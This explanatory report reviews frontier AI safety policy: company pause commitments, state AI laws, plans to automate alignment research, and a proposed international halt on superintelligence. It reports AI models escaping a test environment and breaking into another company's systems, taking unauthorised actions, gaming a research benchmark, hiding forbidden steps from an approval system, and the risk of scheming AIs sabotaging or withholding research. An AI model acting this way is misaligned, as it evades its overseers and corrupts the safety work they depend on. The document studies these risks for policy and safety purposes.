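The threshold was only one reason for OpenAI's pause. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had accidents too, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In mid-August Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, but about two weeks later it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop, yet it apparently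 paused for at least as long as OpenAI, which still had such a rule.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These are real sacrifices, but they are voluntary, and Anthropic can end them at any time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

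Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works similarly. The September 2025 version lists "critical capability levels" for dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind reviews the argument that the model is safe before releasing it. For advanced levels of automated research, it also reviews large-scale internal use. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind stresses that its protections will do much less good if other developers do not adopt similar ones.

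### A promise that costs little at first

Defenders of if-then commitments reply that even a company that doubts the danger can accept one, because the company has to do little until the danger is visible. The commitment can also make the company prepare. Anthropic says its policy forced it to do safety work it might otherwise have put off, and the protections it introduced in May 2025 support this claim.

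But those protections were an engineering task that Anthropic could plan many months ahead. For automated AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced states could not misuse or steal their models, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Nobody has a tested way to ensure the latter for superintelligence. A company that made a strict promise would therefore have to pause for an unknown length of time, when its models were most valuable and its rivals were close behind.

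That the promise is easy to make at first is also a weakness, because a company's willingness to make it in 2023 is little evidence of whether the company will keep it later. Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It kept its promise in 2025, when it could build the safeguard in time, and withdrew the general promise in 2026, before a missing safeguard had forced it to stop alone.

### What the law requires

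A law that binds every developer at once could remove the fear of being the only one to stop. Three American states have turned parts of the company frameworks into legal duties, but none requires a developer to stop when a safeguard is missing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what safeguards they use and how they protect their models from theft. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. However, each developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

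New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed that ban.

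Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and has similar requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits will make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but they cannot make a weak framework stricter.

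SB 53 requires companies to follow their published safety frameworks, but that duty may not cover a company's best-known promises. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents. Even if the policy had been its legal framework, the law would have let Anthropic drop its promise to stop, provided it published the change and its reasons. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and published both the change and its reasons.

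## Plans that rely on AI to solve alignment

A safety framework can require a company to stop when a safeguard is missing, but somebody still has to invent the safeguard. The leading AI companies expect AI to do much of the work of inventing safeguards for superintelligence. They hope to build systems that are good enough at research to help solve alignment but weak enough for people to supervise, and to use them before anyone builds stronger ones.

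The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that solving alignment with the help of AI is easier than leaving the whole job to people. On the human-only route, researchers work out by themselves how to align a superintelligence. On the other route, they first align an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and then use its help to align a superintelligence. Anyone who could complete the human-only route could also complete the second, because the AI researcher should be no harder to align than a superintelligence. The second route might also succeed where the first fails, and it would probably be faster, which matters to Carlsmith because recursive self-improvement could outpace human safety researchers, who are slow and few.

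An AI that can do useful alignment research might not arrive before a dangerous one. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do first-rate alignment research. If so, somebody will have an AI capable of this research before people lose control, but that AI may itself be the danger. Sceptics think the hardest parts of alignment research require an AI that nobody could safely use.

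### Google DeepMind's approach

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published its plan for AI that performs at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, concentrate on two dangers: people who misuse AI, and AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. The company handles misuse through its Frontier Safety Framework, and checks the safeguards by trying to break them. Its approach to misalignment has four steps:

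1. Get good oversight. People struggle to judge the work of a system more capable than they are, so AI helps them. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers while a person acts as judge. Developers then train the model on the resulting judgements.
2. Find the gaps in the training. A model may behave well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones, so developers look for cases that make it fail and train it on those too.
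3. Prepare for a model that is misaligned anyway. The company treats the model like an employee it does not trust, limits what it can do, and uses other AI systems to monitor it.
4. Test the defences. One team tries to show that the plan's assumptions are false, and the company sets out a structured argument, called a safety case, for believing that the system is safe.

The simplest safety case is that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried, but Shah and colleagues warned that this argument might soon stop applying. The most ambitious safety case would rest on understanding a model well enough to certify that its outputs are safe, and they considered that a long way off.

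These plans assume that AI improves fairly smoothly as developers add compute, data and research effort. If so, each generation gives a reasonable preview of the next, and a company can prepare a few steps ahead instead of designing for arbitrarily powerful AI. But progress may still be sudden in calendar time if AI takes over the research.

Whether automated research would keep accelerating depends partly on r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient software has the same effect as more researchers, and each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last when r is above 1. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. The median estimates in several other fields were above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shah and colleagues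 conclude that runaway progress is plausible enough to plan for.

Shah and colleagues expect AI to take on more of the safety work if progress accelerates, so that people can still react in time. OpenAI's 2022 strategy centred on automating alignment research, whereas Shah and colleagues treat automation as a way to speed it up. They describe their approach as a research agenda with many unsolved problems, leave the new risks of superintelligence for later, and think governance is at least as important as the technical work.

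### Greenblatt's five plans

How soon a developer has to rely on AI researchers depends on how much time it has. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possibilities by the political will behind them. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Despite the title, there are five plans:

| Plan | Support it needs | Time for safety work | How people would use the time |
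|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's Plan A | Strong international cooperation | About ten years | Invest heavily in safety while AI becomes more capable slowly and under control |
| Plan B | The US government, which secures a lead over rivals | One to three years | Make a concentrated safety effort before rivals catch up |
| Plan C | The leadership of the leading AI company | Two to nine months | Spend the company's lead on alignment, then hand the work over to AI quickly, even if the arrangement is "janky" |
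| Plan D | A small team inside a company that is mostly uninterested | Very little | Use limited compute to get safety research out of AI and prepare a handover that is plausibly safe |
| Plan E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to build political will, since there is hardly any safety work to improve |

(AI 2040, a scenario that Greenblatt co-wrote in 2026, uses some of the same letters for different plans.)

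The handover is the point at which people stop meaningfully checking that alignment research done by AI is sound and safe. If they had ten years, people could delay the handover until they had good evidence about the AI systems that would take on this work. Under Plan C, they would have to decide within months whether to hand it over.

Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover is 7% under his Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The gap between these personal judgements shows how much he thinks time and support matter. He still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies and do not need a treaty.

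Present conditions fall between Plan C and Plan D. A lead of a few months at most is at the low end of Plan C's range, and Anthropic's recent training delay resembles a short version of that plan. But Anthropic estimated that it used 6% of its research compute on safety in one week, which looks more like Plan D.

### Can people check the work?

Relying on AI to solve alignment seems circular. People need help because they do not know how to make AI trustworthy, yet they would have to trust the AI that helps them. The problem gets worse if each generation of AI provides the evidence that the next is safe, because one untrustworthy generation could corrupt all the later ones. A scheming AI, meaning one that secretly pursues its own goals, could sabotage the alignment research it was asked to do. It could also hold back its best ideas, which would be harder to notice.

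The usual reply is that checking research can be much easier than doing it. A mathematician can follow a proof they would never have found, and a laboratory can repeat an experiment somebody else designed. If people can check the result, they do not have to trust the researcher.

Carlsmith thinks automating research is easiest when the aim is to improve a number, such as a test score. It also works fairly well in ordinary science, where researchers can test predictions and check mathematics. It works worst for conceptual questions, which people can settle only by thinking about them, as in philosophy or forecasting. Alignment includes a good deal of ordinary science, and Carlsmith would automate that part first. The automated researchers could then improve the tools people use to check conceptual work and detect scheming.

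Carlsmith doubts that such tools would let typical online gig workers evaluate new research in string theory, and experts may one day be in the same position with alignment research done by AI. Checking an AI's work also cannot reveal ideas that the AI withholds.

Another response is to keep correcting the AI researcher itself. In a strategy it calls "bumpers", Anthropic would audit a model in several ways during training. If it found signs of misalignment, it would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. It would repeat this until the model appeared well aligned, or change its plans if the attempts kept failing in the same way. The strategy requires audits that a misaligned model cannot pass, though not a full theory of alignment. With weaker audits, repeated attempts could eventually select a model whose faults the audits miss.

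### How well AI did research in 2026

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test of AI models as researchers on a small version of the supervision problem. A weak model trained a stronger one, much as people might have to train a superintelligence. The score was 0 if the stronger model ended up no better than its teacher and 1 if it reached its full potential. Two human researchers worked on the problem for seven days and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, for about $18,000.

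The agents' best method, developed on chat tasks, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but it made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Some agents also tried to game the test. One found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the stronger model always choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

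In a second experiment, by Chen and colleagues, agents reduced ten measurable alignment faults and outperformed 28 experienced researchers. The agents could try more than a hundred methods and learn from the scores, while the researchers each submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for flattery and 96% for exploiting flaws in a task's goal, with the other faults in between.

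Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. This is close to what the companies hope to do with superintelligence. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The comparison covers only the ten faults, and Anthropic did not test whether such improvements persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

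Anthropic found that the agents tried to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 records of their work, sometimes by trying to hide a forbidden step from the system that approved their methods. It was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its written reasoning. But later models solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, as Lindsey warned in December.

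Both experiments gave the agents a clear score to improve. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured a broader skill: designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model under test designed the experiments, and a separate coding agent carried them out. At least two human experts tackled each problem with the same coding agent and the same limits on compute and time. The main measure is

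compute multiplier = (compute the best human expert needed to reach a given result) ÷ (compute the AI needed to reach it)

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

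Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas. They found no component that was new to the literature, but they found none in the human submissions either. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Unlike the best human researchers, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was just luck. These weaknesses would be serious in alignment research, which often has no reliable score.

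Choosing which questions to study is a different skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) compared models' judgement with that of experienced AI safety researchers on 92 pairs of research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Most models were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

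AI is therefore already strong at alignment research where success is easy to measure. Anthropic wants to give AI these well-specified problems so that people have more time for the vaguer ones. But the same skills speed up the development of more capable AI. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, but it suggests that AI that is better at research could leave less time for Greenblatt's plans. The exception may be the first plan, in which governments would control the pace of development.

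### Honest researchers, wrong conclusions

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research done by AIs could lead people to release a misaligned system even if they could be sure the AIs were not scheming. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute and includes Geoffrey Irving.

Someone eventually has to combine the evidence into an estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming. Nobody can safely measure this directly, so researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it reveals about the next system. Experts may disagree about the estimate, and their judgement may be systematically biased.

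Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI's research to be harder to spot than mistakes in human research. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. This is more worrying because reward-seeking grew in the o3 study. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher that gives a test file a name from which the model can tell it is being tested for scheming.

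A set of sound papers can mislead people if the papers share an assumption. Suppose researchers begin by thinking there is a 20% chance that a system is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. If they all depend on the same unproven theory and so amount to a single piece of evidence, the chance is still about 11%. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to produce overlapping evidence because they share the same training and ways of reasoning.

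Human researchers make such mistakes too. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Scientists usually recover from their mistakes because they can keep testing ideas, but a mistake about superintelligence might be permanent.

Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how often this would happen, and they do not reject automated alignment research. They want researchers to solve two unsolved problems: how to predict whether skill at easily checked tasks carries over to difficult judgements, and how to break those judgements into parts that people can assess.

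Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, is more pessimistic. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he predicts that people and AIs working together on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks an honest investigation would conclude that developers must abandon modern methods of building AI, and that developers probably would not listen. His prediction assumes that those methods cannot work, which most AI companies would dispute. Even if he is right, AIs doing alignment research could be useful because, as Carlsmith points out, they could produce evidence of the danger that persuades people to stop.

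### Plans with many conditions

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, a blog post, calls Google DeepMind's plan the best of those from the leading companies, but objects that it needs too many things to go right. The post lists eight conditions:

- AI improves at a fairly predictable pace.
- There is enough time to develop safeguards after dangerous abilities appear.
- Somebody can tell what level of ability is dangerous.
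- Tests can bring out the dangerous abilities a model has.
- People can align the AI that does the alignment research, or easily spot its misalignment, or use it safely without aligning it.
- Google devotes enough compute to alignment when it could use it for something more profitable.
- An AI that is capable enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat.
- An AI weaker than superintelligence can solve alignment.

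Even if each condition is likely, all eight together may not be. If each has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that they all hold is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%

A second plan can help a great deal. If it also has a 43% chance of success and is independent of the first, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.43)² ≈ 0.68, or 68%

The post therefore recommends "breadth-first" plans, which include measures that still work when the assumptions behind others fail. The same idea applies within a plan, where the fifth condition is safer than the others because it offers three ways to succeed. If the three were independent and each had a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 87.5%.

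The 90% figure is only an illustration, and the calculation is harsh on Google DeepMind because it counts the plan as a complete failure if any condition fails. A company that misjudged one danger threshold might still catch the problem through monitoring. Shah and colleagues also include a second line of defence in case the model is misaligned, which the post cites approvingly as an example of breadth.

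Real conditions are not independent either. If alignment turns out to be easy, people will probably find it easier to align the AI researcher, to spot its faults, and to finish the work in time. If it is hard, several of these conditions may fail together. This correlation raises a single plan's chance of success above 43%, but it also makes a similar second plan less useful, because both plans tend to fail in the same circumstances.

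Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each condition has a 99% chance of holding if alignment is easy and an 81% chance if it is hard, so the average is still 90%. The table gives the chance of success with one plan, with a second plan of the same kind, and with a different second plan whose 43% chance of success does not depend on how hard alignment is.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Overall |
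|---|---|---|---|
| One plan | 92% | 19% | 55% |
| Two similar plans | 99% | 34% | 67% |
| Two plans of different kinds | 96% | 54% | 75% |

The second similar plan adds only 12 percentage points overall, compared with 25 when the plans' outcomes were independent. The different plan adds 20, mostly when alignment is hard. Two companies that both intend to have AI solve alignment therefore provide weak insurance, particularly if they use similar training methods and have to finish at about the same time.

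A second plan would be more useful if it depended on different things, such as whether governments can agree to stop. The post's example of a broad plan is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who consider four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They prefer that governments build the ability to shut down dangerous AI development and then halt it. According to the post, this strategy depends on the fewest conditions. Its main conditions are political, so it could work even if alignment proved too hard for both people and AI, but it could also fail for political reasons if alignment were easy.

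## Calls for a halt: from the 2023 open letter to a draft treaty

People who doubt that anyone, human or AI, will solve alignment in time want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Since 2023 their proposals have grown from a request for a six-month pause to a plan for inspectors in every large data centre. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty of 15 articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

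### The request for six months

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. More than 1,100 people soon signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to Fortune (2023), the signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable but did not explain how to verify it. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Developers could keep working on existing systems, mainly to make them safer and more reliable.

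No leading company paused, and no government intervened. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Scher and colleagues report that he has since explained his part in the AI race by saying it would happen without him. Other developers could reason the same way, and the letter gave them no way to check on one another. It also did not tie the six-month pause to any result in safety research.

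Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused to sign the letter. In TIME he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but far too little. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making smarter-than-human AI safe could easily take half as long. He argued that researchers would have to succeed on the first critical try, and that a company might pass the point where the danger begins without noticing, because nobody could calculate where that point was.

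Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for armed forces. Governments would track every AI chip sold, cap the compute anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. His figure of 30 years is only an analogy, since we can infer little about how long it will take to make AI safe from how long it took to make it capable. But he recognised that better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap, a problem every later proposal of this kind has had to address.

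### The overhang objection

Critics of pauses often warn of an "overhang", a stock of chips and ideas that builds up during a pause. When the pause ends, developers could use it all at once, skipping several generations of models to build a much more powerful one. Bostrom shares this worry.

Two growth rates give a rough idea of how large the jump after a pause could be. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means that developers can reach the same level of ability with a sixth of the compute they needed a year before. If available compute kept growing fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold during a pause, developers could train a model with about five times the effective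 compute of the last one after six months (√4 × √6 ≈ 4.9), and nearly 14,000 times after three years (4³ × 6³).

These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because companies would have less reason to buy chips for training runs they were not allowed to carry out. They would still buy some to serve customers, and could later use those for training. Even in the worst case, the jump would only bring AI to the level it would have reached without a pause, so superintelligence would not arrive any earlier. Safety researchers would have had extra time, but would have lost the chance to study the intermediate models.

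Governments could reduce that loss by raising the cap in steps, so that researchers could study each new level before developers moved to the next. This works only if governments still control the process when the pause ends. If an agreement broke down suddenly, every developer could use the whole stock at once, and the race would be closer than before because some companies would have caught up during the pause. The surest way to prevent an overhang is to limit chip production and research as well as training. The signatories of the 2023 letter did not ask for that, but the MIRI draft includes it.

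### Halting when AI becomes dangerous, or until it is safe

In late 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed an if-then commitment between governments called the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under the treaty, described in TIME, the United States, China and other signatories would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes in the member countries would decide when AI had reached that point. A company could still develop a general-purpose model if it showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below about 0.002%, which the Observatory gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors.

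The Observatory saw little political support for an immediate halt and thought the advances still needed for human-level AI might take a long time. But it wanted a treaty in place early, because one breakthrough could cut that time to months.

Like the companies' promises, this plan depends on somebody noticing the danger in time. Engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor using failure rates and decades of experience, but nobody has comparable data for AI. A strict regulator would therefore have to reject almost every new frontier model, while a lenient one could approve them on a hunch. In 2024 the Observatory wrote that all existing AI was far below the danger level, but the institutes would find that harder to say after July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

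Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025. According to Scher and colleagues, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Statement reversed the burden of proof in the conditional treaty, which lets development continue until there is evidence of danger.

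Requiring public support addresses Häggström's complaint that nobody has asked the world's population to accept the risk. Scientific consensus would be hard to reach, given how much experts disagree, but it would not guarantee safety, because scientists could agree and still be wrong, particularly if they relied on AI research with the kinds of hidden errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe. The Statement also leaves open who would judge whether either condition had been met, and how a ban would work.

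### Senator Sanders's bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and obtain approval before releasing it. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that would dissolve them.

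The bill's reach depends on its definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Some current models arguably fit that description. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes the bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September more narrowly, as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

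The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Existing models sometimes deceive people, and some may give useful help with biological weapons. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but the new department would have to decide how much deception or weapons knowledge would trigger the ban.

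*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. It quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, which the company had since withdrawn. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But Fortune gave the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that whoever wins the race for superintelligence "wins".

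Some critics object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Casar and Sanders would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they think developers in another country would probably catch up in a couple of years, so their draft treaty is meant to bind the whole world.

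### How the draft treaty would work

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other members. A technical body would run the inspections and could change the detailed rules, but any Council member could veto its decisions.

The draft treaty limits compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute is a rough proxy for those abilities, and inspectors can measure it.

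| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Ban |

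Developers already train models above these limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and developers had produced 50 to 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025. The draft treaty would let people keep using those models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because algorithms may improve and because setting it too high could be disastrous. They call their numbers best guesses.

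To enforce the limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, and bring it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to carry out 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely if inspectors had to move them.

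Inspectors would then check that companies were running existing models and not training new ones. Training with today's methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slower cables could prevent it. Inspectors would also use cameras, measure power use and rerun declared computations. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. New chips would be easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them.

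The treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips and methods of spreading a training run across many small sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, could continue.

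### Why a compute cap is not enough

Without the research limits, the cap would soon allow much more capable models. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve in three years what takes 216 (6³) times as many today. Lowering the cap, as Yudkowsky suggested, would work only for a while. To offset three years of progress, governments would have to lower it to about 5 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the treaty's monitoring threshold. By then, 16 chips that would now take two years to reach the cap could train an equally capable model in about three and a half days.

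Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of a threefold yearly gain and reached the same conclusion, but with a longer timeline. They warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. Governments might be unable to monitor those computers, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try. They would rather restrict the research of a fairly small number of specialists.

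The next table shows how well the restrictions would have to work. The first two rows use the estimates of past progress, and the other two show the effect if the treaty slowed progress to a gain of 50% or 10% a year. The last column gives the time until somebody could use an amount of computation in the unmonitored range to train a model that now requires the full 10²⁴ operations.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a fixed cap after 3 years | After 10 years | Time until unmonitored training is equally powerful |
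|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 216 times | 60 million times | 2.6 years |
| 3 times | 27 times | 59,000 times | 4.2 years |
| 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 58 times | 11 years |
| 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 48 years |

A halt that might last for decades therefore needs research restrictions that stop nearly all progress, because halving the pace would not be enough. Such restrictions may be more achievable than they sound. Past gains came from a large, well-funded field whose members published freely and could test their ideas on ever more chips, and a ban would remove most of those advantages. Developers also could not legally use a secret discovery in any run above 10²² operations, because it would not be on the approved list of methods. Inspectors would test models trained below the cap to see whether progress was continuing.

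But progress can come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another such invention could undermine the treaty with little warning, as could a different kind of AI that needs few chips, which a handful of researchers might develop on ordinary hardware. A cap on training also doesn't limit how much compute a finished model may use while it works on a problem, and models have become better at using that compute.

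The head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but under the Council's voting rules the change would expire after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore keep the cap too high.

### Why not wait and pause later?

Bostrom would pause only once superintelligence exists, while Scher and colleagues want to stop well before then. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so anyone who plans to stop just in time could easily stop too late.

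They also argue that control becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists. Before then, inspectors only have to prevent large training runs. Afterwards, they also have to control what people do with the model, including any stolen or published copies. If the model can do AI research, it may find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on chips. Chips would also spread to more places, and governments that came to see AI as decisive for their security might build secret data centres.

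MIRI's disagreement with Bostrom depends on whether people can safely confine a superintelligence while they study it. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 supports MIRI's position, although a company preparing for superintelligence would presumably build stronger confinement.

Events since 2025 also support the claim that waiting makes a halt harder to enforce. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that people could use existing models to bring superintelligence much closer, so they designed their draft treaty mainly to control training. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Part of the draft may therefore already be out of date, because a treaty signed now would probably also have to control the use of the best existing models. Scher and colleagues expected such controls to require more invasive inspections.

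### Liberty

The treaty would give governments considerable power over scientists. The United States and China would decide what AI researchers may study, and officials could interview researchers, monitor their jobs, place auditors in their workplaces and punish them for pursuing restricted research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of them critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many of them work on subjects close to the restricted ones.

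Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is more dangerous to liberty. They argue that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and they might be impossible to remove. They add that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow rules and international supervision would make abuse less likely.

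Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it is far away or impossible, people would give up some of their freedom for very little. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks. American courts have never settled whether the government may suppress nuclear ideas that private citizens develop on their own, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided the question. AI research involves many more private companies and civilian uses than nuclear research does, so legal challenges to restrictions on it would be likely.

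### Secret projects

A country might sign the treaty and secretly break it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 or more H100s from their size and power consumption. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

At the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume for 16 chips, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ cap in about 12 days and 30 times that within a year. This need not be catastrophic, since the cap is deliberately far below the level they consider dangerous with 2025 algorithms. The margin would shrink if the secret project also had better algorithms, which is another reason the treaty depends on the research limits.

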